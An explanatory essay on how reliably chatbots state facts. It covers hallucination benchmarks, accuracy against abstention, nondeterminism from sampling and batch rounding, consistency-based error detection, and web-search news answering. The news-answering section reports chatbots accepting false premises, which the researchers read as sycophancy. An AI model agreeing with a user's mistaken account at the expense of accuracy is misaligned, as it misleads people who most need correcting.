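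### A model that knows more and a model that guesses less

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has both the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference means that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. On the remaining 9% it declines or gives a partial answer. So out of 100 questions Fable fails to get 21 right, and it answers 12 of those 21 wrongly, which makes its guessing rate about 57%. Yet of the 91 questions that it answers either rightly or wrongly, it gets 79 right, a precision of roughly 87%. (This sets partial answers aside. If all of the other nine were partial answers, 79% of its answers would be fully correct.)

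Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest guessing rates, at about 4%. The page's written summary names only the top three models on each measure, and no Gemini 4 model is among the three most accurate, but the ranking limits how accurate they can be. If a model's accuracy is $A$ percent and it guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, its net score is

$$A - 0.04\,(100 - A) = 1.04A - 4.$$

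The third-best net score is 64, and neither Gemini model is in the top three, so $A$ can't be much above 65. The table compares Fable with a model that guesses as often as Gemini, at three possible levels of accuracy.

| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4% guessing, 65% accuracy | 4% guessing, 40% accuracy | 4% guessing, 20% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 65 | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong | 12 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
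| Declined or partial | 9 | 33.6 | 57.6 | 76.8 |
| Precision | 87% | 98% | 94% | 86% |

A low guessing rate therefore doesn't guarantee high precision. If Gemini's accuracy is above about 21%, its answers are more likely to be right than Fable's. Gemini 3 Pro got more than half of the original questions right, so its successors probably score well above 21%, unless they decline to answer most of the questions they could get right.

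For a record, the low-guessing model is the better choice if its accuracy is near the upper limit. A reader who finds no entry in a reference book looks elsewhere, but one who finds a wrong entry has no reason to. Someone who copies a date into a visa form without checking it should prefer 98% precision and accept a refusal on every third question. A historian who will check every date against a document anyway may prefer Fable, which gives 14 more correct leads per 100 questions but also about 11 more false ones. By the same figures, Gemini at 65% accuracy is the better choice if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of a right one. At 40% accuracy, the harm would have to be about four times the benefit.

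### What changed in a year

When the test appeared in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), stated that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to the model's accuracy, which was 14 points higher than the previous leader's. In the last results before the revision, reported in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

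The current best score of 67 comes from different questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4.8. But easier questions don't explain the rise. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original because Artificial Analysis removed questions that models tended to get right.

The results of four models on the original test show where the improvement came from. The shares of wrong answers and the precision are calculated from the published figures.

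| Model | When | Accuracy | Wrong | Precision | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 54% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 54% | 40% | 57% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 55% | 22% | 71% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 67% | 24% | 74% | 73% |

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have much better precision than the earlier models, but for different reasons. Fable 5.1 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.1 Opus, though it guessed more often when it didn't have the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many correctly as Gemini 3 Pro and guessed far less.

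### Knowing more, or knowing one's limits

The Gemini result matters for an argument in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, May 2026). Yona and Matias work at Google Research, and Geva at Tel Aviv University. They argue that most gains in factual accuracy came from putting more facts into models, and few from models getting better at distinguishing what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that the second kind of gain is inherently hard.

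Calibration and discrimination are different properties of a model's confidence. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help it decide which answers to withhold. For that it needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Researchers measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, scores on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75 questions out of 100 right, with discrimination of 0.71. To cut its errors from 25% to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 of the 75. With discrimination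 of 0.85 it lost about 28%, and the loss fell below 5% only when discrimination reached about 0.95. They call this loss a "utility tax" and think companies are often unwilling to accept it.

Yona and colleagues plot published results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the SimpleQA questions. Most leading models rarely declined and made many errors. Those that made fewer errors mostly did so by declining a lot, so they also gave fewer right answers. No model combined high accuracy with few errors. Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models learned through training to confess deliberate rule-breaking, but this didn't carry over to hallucinations. They take this to mean that a model can't report an error it has no internal sign of.

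The two Claude models in the table fit their account well, but Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't. In early 2026 Artificial Analysis listed its accuracy at 55%, compared with 56% by then for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that its guessing rate had dropped by 38 points. Wrong answers thus fell from about 40 to about 22 per 100 questions, while right answers fell by one. If Google had made the older model decline at random until it gave only 22 wrong answers, that model would have lost about 25 right answers as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have known more than its predecessor but declined some questions it could have answered correctly, so that the two changes cancelled out. That would be quite a coincidence, but the published scores can't rule it out.

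The Gemini 4 models' guessing rate of 4% looks like a stronger counterexample, but a low rate is weak evidence by itself, because a model can achieve it by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, and that doesn't show unusual insight into its own knowledge. Yona and colleagues propose judging a method more fairly, by whether it gives more right answers at the same error rate. If a Gemini 4 model has an accuracy near 65%, with fewer than two wrong answers per 100 questions, it comes close to the combination of high accuracy and few errors that they found no model achieving. If its accuracy is 25%, it is giving up right answers to avoid wrong ones, as they describe.

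Forcing a model to answer every question can show how much it withholds. When Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, their figures implied that by declining, the model gave up about a quarter of its right answers and avoided nearly three quarters of its wrong ones, so it could partly tell them apart. This suggests that the conjecture is too pessimistic about how far models can improve, but right that accuracy figures alone don't show whether they have improved.

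Yona and colleagues want a model to give uncertain answers rather than decline, and to express doubt that matches its internal confidence. The more likely it was to give a different answer if asked again, the more doubt it would express. Reference books have long done something similar by printing "c." before an uncertain date. If a model is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 answers it holds with 60% confidence are right. Declining would lose all of them, while hedging keeps them and warns the reader to check. But hedging helps only if the model hedges more when it is less sure, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that current models mostly sound confident even when they aren't. Hedging also wouldn't flag errors the model is sure about. AA-Omniscience gives no credit for hedged answers. In an example from its grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment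 but suggests two philosophers, one of them the right one, and this counts as not attempted.

### Hard questions and everyday ones

Fable's 12% rate of wrong answers comes from a test of deliberately difficult questions, so it doesn't measure how much of what Fable tells people is false. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested them on models from many companies to make sure that enough were difficult. The revision then removed questions that had become easy. The test therefore leaves out most of what people ordinarily ask, and Jackson and colleagues warn that their comparisons of models may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

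To see how much this matters, suppose that 10 of someone's 100 questions are as hard as those in the test, and that Fable gets 99% of the other 90 right and the rest wrong. It would then give about 97 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and decline or partly answer 1. Its precision would be about 98%, up from 87%. Its guessing rate would rise from 57% to about 70%, because that measure ignores all the questions the model gets right. (The mix of questions is invented, but any mix with mostly easy questions gives a similar picture.)

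In other respects the test is easier than ordinary use. Each question has a single correct answer and includes the necessary context, and the instructions invite the model to say when it doesn't know, which few users think to do. All the questions are in English, many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, and fewer than 2% of the original questions were about facts that first became available in 2025. So a question about last month's election or a village councillor's birthday may be harder for a model answering from memory than anything in the test.

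## Repeatable software and variable answers

A benchmark score measures how a model does over thousands of questions, but someone who looks up one birthday also needs the answer to be the same tomorrow. People tend to assume that a model passes this test of stability because they are using a computer.

### What people expect of software

Suppose a payroll program works out people's ages on a given day from their dates of birth. People expect the program to be deterministic, meaning that the same date of birth gives the same age every time. They expect the age to follow from rules that a programmer wrote and another programmer can read. If the program gets the age wrong for people born on 29 February, they expect somebody to find the faulty line, fix it and check that the error has gone.

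Software developers have habits that protect these expectations. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that when a program relies on somebody else's component, developers number each version of the component, test new versions, and decide whether to adopt them. It contrasts this with language models that companies host and alter themselves. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes free-software projects that go further, ensuring that anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same program, bit for bit. Users can then check that the program they run matches the published source.

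A trained model has no source code in this sense. According to Hatta, its behavior depends on the training code, the training text, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, and the software and hardware. Nobody can rebuild the weights from only one of these, or audit a model with a trillion weights by reading it. So a chatbot's answer about a birthday doesn't follow from any written rule. But this doesn't explain why the answer changes, because the weights normally stay the same from one question to the next.

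### Why the same question gets different answers

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of variation by where they enter the system. The table adapts this scheme to a chatbot and adds the wording of the question as another cause.

| Cause | What differs between two attempts | What would hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random numbers that pick each token | Temperature zero, or the same random numbers |
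| Rounding | The last digits of the model's scores | Adding numbers in the same order every time |
| Context | Hidden instructions, remembered conversations, search results | Supplying exactly the same text |
| Updates | The weights, the filters or the server software | A numbered version that the company leaves alone |
| Wording | The question itself | Nothing, since the input really is different |

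Sampling is the most familiar cause and the easiest to control. A computer's "random" numbers come from a procedure that starts from a number called a seed, so a program with the same seed and the same probabilities picks the same tokens. But, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed can't stop a web page from changing or fix the hidden conditions on a company's servers. (The context can also depend on who is asking.)

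Updates are harder for users to notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test of 189 services through which ten companies offered models to other programs. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token from each service and recorded its probability. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. All but three affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be more stable. Two of the companies replied that they couldn't share details. The results show that a service can change under the same name, though a shift in probabilities may not change any fact in an answer.

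Recognising an update from a model's answers requires knowing how much they vary without one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

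Wording still affects the best current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions, which differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The tasks are simple, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph, and at least three out of four people solved the first question in each group. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. Its score fell to 92.4% when it had to answer all four versions correctly four times each. Claude Fable 5.2's score fell from 93.4% to 73.7%.

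When one of the twelve best models failed on any of the four versions of an easy question, it usually failed on only one and solved the other three on every try. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, and most of these questions test vision or reasoning rather than memory for facts, so the scores don't measure how often a chatbot gets a birthday wrong.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

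Answers can vary even at temperature zero, when the program always picks the most probable token and no randomness should remain. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, explains why.

Part of the explanation is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. A computer that kept three digits would store the sum of 1230 and 23.4 as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can affect the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

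For a given workload, the calculations that produce a model's answer follow a fixed order on a graphics chip. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication of tables of numbers a thousand times on such a chip and got exactly the same result every time. Many people had blamed the varying order on the chips because they do many calculations at once. If a chip added results in whatever order they finished, the totals would differ from run to run.

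But the workload changes. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it chooses the order of additions that is fastest for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum $a+b+c+d$. When only one request is waiting, the chip splits the sum between two processing units and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. When four requests are waiting, there is enough work to give each unit whole sums, and each unit adds the numbers from left to right.

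Suppose the numbers are 1230, 4, 4 and 4, and the chip rounds to three digits after each addition:

- On a quiet server, $1230+4$ rounds to 1230 and $4+4$ is 8. Together they make 1238, which rounds to 1240.
- On a busy server, $1230+4$ rounds to 1230, and so do the next two additions. The total is 1230.

The exact sum is 1242. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but a model does an enormous number of additions for each token. Only the size of the batch affects the answer, not the text of other users' requests, and a user cannot see or control that size. The server is deterministic in that an identical batch of requests would give identical results, but the user cannot recreate the batch.

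Such small differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues ran four open models, varying the number of other requests in the batch, and recorded each token's probability. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. So rounding would rarely change a model's answer from Paris to London for the place where Adolphe Adam died, but it could decide between Rome and Florence when a model gives both the same probability.

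### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab then measured the effect on whole answers by giving a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that the physicist Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Most of the variety must have arisen later, since the 992 texts with "Queens" also differed from one another.

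The researchers then changed the computation so that the order of additions for each request no longer depended on batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one component.

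Later work has looked for faster ways to get the same result. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed that the modified computation can slow a server enough that a company might hesitate to use it. Their server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower method. They propose generating tokens the fast way, rechecking them in blocks of fixed size, and going back whenever the check gives a different token. For more than half of requests, the system never has to go back, and requests that don't need a repeatable answer can skip the check.

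Zhao and colleagues keep the batch the same size instead. Their system processes each question on its own, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries while it generates the answers. It handled 15% to 324% more work than the modified computation. The answers are guaranteed to repeat only with the same weights, settings, hardware and software, so a company that moved its chatbot to new chips could still change them.

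Servers often save their calculations for text they have already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and reusing them can also change a model's answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this by sending one request at a time, which ruled out any effect from other users' requests. Repeated runs matched in every token when reuse was off. When it was on, a small open model took a different course in 37.4% of multi-step tasks, and in 82.5% when its weights were stored in a more compressed form. On school mathematics problems, some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

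Repeatable answers are therefore technically possible, but Gond and colleagues observed in January 2026 that developers used them mainly for debugging and verification. For someone using an ordinary chatbot, sampling probably causes more variation than rounding does, but the Feynman experiment shows that turning sampling off is not enough to make answers repeatable.

### Variation without error, and error without variation

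Queens is part of New York City, so all 1,000 texts were right about Feynman's birthplace, though some were more precise than others. A record of facts should therefore keep its facts consistent, but its wording can vary. The less precise answer would still be inadequate on a form that asks for the borough.

The opposite case, a consistent but wrong answer, is worse. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. If its developers had made it fully deterministic, it might have answered 3 July every time, to everyone who typed the same question. That answer would still be wrong, but it would look more trustworthy than three contradictory dates.

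Models can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question in a four-option general-knowledge test ten times. At a low temperature, Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, chose the same answer at least nine times on 98% of the questions. That repeated answer was wrong on 18% of all the questions.

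Ordinary software can be consistently wrong too. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year and accepts 29 February 1900, a day that never existed. Microsoft copied the mistake from an older spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, so that dates would match in both programs. It has left the mistake in place because correcting it would shift the dates in existing spreadsheets.

People can still learn more from Excel's mistake than from a model's, because Excel's follows from a rule. Microsoft can state exactly which dates it affects, and users can work around it. A wrong answer from a model reveals much less about other questions, even very similar ones. Kelly and colleagues measured how often models got all four related questions right on every try, and compared this with the rate expected if failures on the four were unrelated. For Gemini 4 Carbon the figures were 80.5% and 77.4%, and for the twelve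 best models the gap was never more than 7.8 percentage points. If a single faulty rule caused the failures in a group, they would occur together much more often.

Conventional software and language models also differ less in repeatability than people suppose. Many online programs change without notice, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can keep the same weights for years. But keeping the weights fixed doesn't produce a readable rule for any of the model's answers.

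### The same 22 questions every day for ten weeks

The experiments above hold nearly everything constant. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is about chatbots in everyday conditions. Staff at the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, collecting about 1,500 answers per chatbot. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

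Full Fact considers a chatbot consistent if it gives "materially the same answer" over time and when the question is reworded. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" would presumably count as consistent. Many answers were reliable and accurate, but a handful were clearly inconsistent, including one case in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

The chatbots had weaknesses besides inconsistency. They sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot that made this second mistake every day for ten weeks would be consistent, but it would still misinform users in the other parts of the country.

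Asking a chatbot the same question every day can show that its answer changed, but can't easily show why. A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may have been updated overnight or found a better web page, or it may give both answers every day in varying proportions. Asking ten times each day would help distinguish the last possibility from the others. A change can also be for the better, as when the government changes a benefit rate and the chatbot updates its answer. A printed reference book would show that change with a new edition and a date, whereas a chatbot may give only the new figure.

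### Asking again to expose a guess

Variation in a model's answers can expose guesses. If a model has no information about a birthday and picks dates at random, two attempts will agree only about once in 365. Three different dates for Kalai's birthday are therefore good evidence that the model was guessing, even for someone who doesn't know the right one. The method is weaker for yes-or-no questions, where two blind guesses agree half the time, but ten blind guesses would all agree only once in 512.

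SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, automates this by generating several answers and measuring how much they differ. Simply comparing words would raise false alarms, since the 80 texts about Feynman might all be true. Another method, semantic entropy, first groups answers by meaning. In the example that *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives, "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go into the same group. If $p(C_i)$ is the probability of group $C_i$, which one can estimate from its share of the answers, the semantic entropy is

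$$SE = -\sum_i p(C_i)\,\log p(C_i).$$

With natural logarithms, ten answers that all give the same birthday score 0. If five give one date, three a second and two a third, the score is about 1.03. Ten different dates score about 2.30. For Feynman's birthplace, 992 of the 1,000 answers agree, so the score would be only about 0.05 even if a program put "Queens, New York" and "New York City" in separate groups. A chatbot could withhold an answer when the score is above some limit.

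The score measures agreement, so it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that SelfCheckGPT can catch arbitrary inventions but misses wrong answers that a model reliably repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these errors self-consistent, and applies the term only when 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's most probable answer.

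How often a model repeats the same wrong answer depends on the model and the task. In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model answered each question ten times, and about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten. Figures from Pinhanez and colleagues suggest that the share is much larger for bigger models. In the table, a steady answer is one that the model gave at least nine times out of ten, and the last column is calculated from their results.

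| Model | Temperature | Steady and right | Steady and wrong | Share of errors that were steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 95% |

Asking Llama 3.3 70B again would thus have exposed about one error in twenty. Multiple choice makes the problem look worse than it would be for birthdays, because a model with only three wrong options is more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. At the higher temperature, the models gave fewer steady answers, but a larger share of them were right. For the small Llama model, that share rose from 73% to 86%.

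The best current models leave even less variation to work with. The scores that Kelly and colleagues report for GPT-6.2 Astra imply that, if it tries the same question four times, it gets all four right 97.5% of the time, all four wrong 2.1% of the time, and a mixture only 0.4% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, a mixture is the result 31% of the time. Four wrong answers may still differ from one another, and asking again would then give a warning. But as models improve, a reader should probably expect agreement between attempts to become more common and to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. (Asking a different model is another kind of check, with problems of its own.)

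If a chatbot always gave the same text for the same question, users could no longer expose a guess by asking twice and comparing the answers. The company could still generate several answers behind the scenes and warn users when those answers disagreed.

### Correcting an entry, a program and a model

Someone who finds a wrong birthday in a Wikipedia article can correct it. The page's history keeps the old version and shows which account made the edit and when. The next reader sees the new date, and nobody has to check whether the edit changed anyone else's birthday. Copies on other websites may keep the mistake, but anyone can compare them with the corrected article.

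Software takes more work to correct. A developer has to reproduce the fault, then find and change the code responsible, which may break something else. Developers therefore run tests before they release a new version, and often add one for the fault they have just repaired, so that they will notice if it returns. Users get the correction when they install the new version, and can check the version number to see whether they have it.

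A company that learns of a wrong birthday in a chatbot has several options, none of which amounts to changing one entry:

- It can add a hidden instruction or a filter. This may be quick, but other products that use the same model keep the error.
- It can train the model further on the right date, at the risk of disturbing other answers.
- It can have the chatbot look the date up, in which case the answer depends on the source it finds.

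Whatever the method, a correction to a chatbot is harder to check than a correction to an encyclopedia, where one look at the article confirms that a birth date is now right. Suppose a retrained chatbot still gives the old date once in every 100 attempts. Somebody who tests it 20 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 attempts without a mistake, and those would cover only one way of asking the question. Someone who asks how old the person is, or who else was born on that day, may still get an answer based on the wrong date.

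Publishing a correction doesn't by itself correct a language model. The charity Full Fact has written about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's article doesn't change Grok's weights, so it will help the next person who asks only if Grok finds it in a search or is later trained on it.

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that businesses building on another company's model do as software developers do, running a fixed set of tests on every update and rejecting any update that fails. The set could include tests for known factual errors. These wouldn't locate the cause of an error, but they could show that it had come back. This works only if the business can see that the model has been updated and can stay on the old version. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model a company describes in its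 compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using, so even when a company says it has fixed a wrong date, customers may not know whether their chatbot has the fix.

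## Answers that search the web and cite sources

Retrieval means searching for documents in response to a question and using them to answer it. A chatbot that looks up a birthday this way uses a web page as its record of the fact, so it no longer depends only on what it learned in training. The answer can still be wrong, because the chatbot may find the wrong page, misread the right one, or rely on a page that contains an error.

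### From a question to a linked answer

Chatbots with a search tool differ in detail, but most go through five steps:

1. Forming a query. The model turns the user's question into search terms.
2. Ranking. A search engine picks pages from its index, the store of pages it has collected, and lists the ones it rates most relevant first. A page that isn't in the index can't appear.
3. Reading. Software copies passages from some of these pages into the text that the model receives along with the question.
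4. Writing. The model generates an answer token by token, as it always does. The passages make certain words more probable, but the weights still affect every token.
5. Linking. The chatbot attaches the addresses of web pages to the answer, or to particular sentences in it.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that went wrong at the second step. The question, in Hindi, was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%. According to the researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the chatbot instead found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%, which was a correct reading of that page.

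Of the five tests of a record, retrieval helps most with traceability, because a link can show who made a statement and when. It can also help with correction. OpenAI couldn't edit Max Schrems's birthday in its model, but the owner of a web page can edit a date there, and a chatbot that reads the page afterwards may give the new one. Retrieval also improves accuracy for recent facts, which training on older text can't supply. It doesn't make answers stable, since search results change, and it doesn't give everyone the same version, since two chatbots may read different pages.

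### Six chatbots and the day's news

Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, measured how well chatbots with web search answer questions about news that is only hours old. From 9 to 22 February 2026, their program collected the top 15 articles each day from six regional BBC services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, in the language of the articles. The questions were about details, such as the time and exact location of a Lamborghini crash on VIP Road in Kanpur. Six chatbots each answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 responses in total. The chatbots had web search switched on and could use any source, not only the BBC.

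| Chatbot | Right | Right when the question held a false premise | Noticed the false premise | Answers with a link | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested | 98.3% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
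| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested | 86.2% | 0.0% |

Four of the six were right more than 90% of the time. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test that used weekly news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The questions were different, but the improvement is large. (Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead over Grok 4 means little, since Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions.)

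Multiple choice makes the scores higher than they would be in ordinary use. On 6 April the researchers gave the chatbots one day's questions both with and without the answer options. The chatbots got 87% right with the options and about 70% without them. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply five options, so 70% is probably closer to the accuracy they would get from this group of chatbots. Even that may be too high, because the questions were precisely worded and the BBC is easier to find on the web than most local newspapers.

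Search accounted for much of the success. When the researchers switched it off for the US and Canada questions, scores fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Some of the remaining right answers must have been lucky guesses, since each question had five options and a random guess would be right 20% of the time. A model would score 57% if it knew or could infer about 46% of the answers and guessed the rest.

### When the search finds another page

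The chatbots made 1,497 errors, which three language models sorted into eight categories. In 39% of cases, the chatbot had found no sufficiently relevant page. In another 33%, as with the merchant sailors, it had found a page on the same subject that gave different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. The three models all agreed on just 55% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but this can hardly change the finding that chatbots failed to find the right page far more often than they misread it.

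A model can find a page and still not follow it. In 8% of errors, the model favored its own reasoning or earlier beliefs over what it had retrieved. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21%.

Some of the answers based on a different page may have been correct. The BBC article served as the answer key, so a chatbot that gave a different figure from another respectable source was marked wrong. One article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles. The usual figure is 4,096 km, or about 2,545 miles, and a chatbot that gave this more exact figure was marked wrong. Such cases inflate the error rate, but they also reveal a weakness of retrieval. Someone who consults two reference books can see where they disagree, but a chatbot may give only the figure from the higher-ranked page, so the user doesn't learn that there is another.

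Accuracy averaged 79% in Hindi, compared with 89–91% for each of the other services, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the gap to search rather than to the models' grasp of Hindi. Search raised GPT-5's score by 31 points on the US and Canada questions but by only 15 points on the Hindi ones, and models from all four companies tended to make the same wrong substitutions.

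They also point out that chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The difference was small, with English Wikipedia making up 3.1% of those citations and Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi-language outlet, 2.2%. All the questions came from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get. BBC Hindi also carried more local, transport and education stories, which were difficult for the chatbots in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic narrows the gap but does not close it.

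### Questions that contain a mistake

People misremember names and mix up events, so the researchers also tested questions with one fact altered. They gave four of the chatbots 100 such questions each, based on four days of US and Canada news, and added a sixth answer choice, "Insufficient information to answer".

In one question, chatbots had to identify the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. One option copied the BBC article's description of the nine victims word for word: six friends, including a pair of sisters, and three mountain guides. The other options also added up to nine people, so a chatbot could have rejected every option by counting.

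The same four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on unaltered questions from those days. When the questions contained a false premise, their scores fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Random guessing among six options would score 17%. GPT-5 failed to detect the false premise 64% of the time.

Detecting a false premise and answering correctly were partly separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false premises but chose the right answer only 55% of the time. Grok 4 detected fewer but chose the right answer more often, because its search often found the correct facts anyway. Pointing out a false premise still warns the user, even if the chatbot then picks a wrong answer.

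Suzgun and colleagues interpret these failures as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In their view, the model accepts the user's version of events and then looks for material that fits it. But in the avalanche question, simply matching phrases from the article to the options would produce the same wrong answer.

The researchers designed these questions to mislead, and nobody knows how often ordinary questions contain such mistakes. If one in twenty did, GPT-5's overall score on this kind of news would fall from 88% to about 85%. That average would obscure the fact that the additional errors all affect people who are already mistaken and most need correcting.

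### Different outlets for the same event

Chatbots answering the same questions cited different outlets. Grok 4 included a BBC link in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera for Arabic questions, and Claude often cited Aaj Tak for Hindi questions. In four of the six regions, Claude was the only chatbot that never cited the Guardian.

Search quality doesn't fully explain these differences. The BBC uses its website's robots.txt file to tell AI companies' programs which pages not to access, and it has threatened legal action against companies that copy its articles without permission. A chatbot whose maker complies will cite the BBC less, however good its search is. Users can't see these arrangements, which partly determine whose reporting on an event they get.

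Models that cite different sources can still give the same facts. Although Grok 4 cited the BBC four times as often as Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini was wrong on 4.4% of the questions and Grok on 5.0%, so the two must have given the same correct answer to at least 90.6% of them. But a multiple-choice test only measures agreement on the detail being tested, not differences in what full answers emphasise or leave out.

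The number of links did not predict accuracy either. Gemini 3 Pro attached links least often but ranked third in accuracy, ahead of GPT-5, which attached them to nearly all its answers and ranked fifth.

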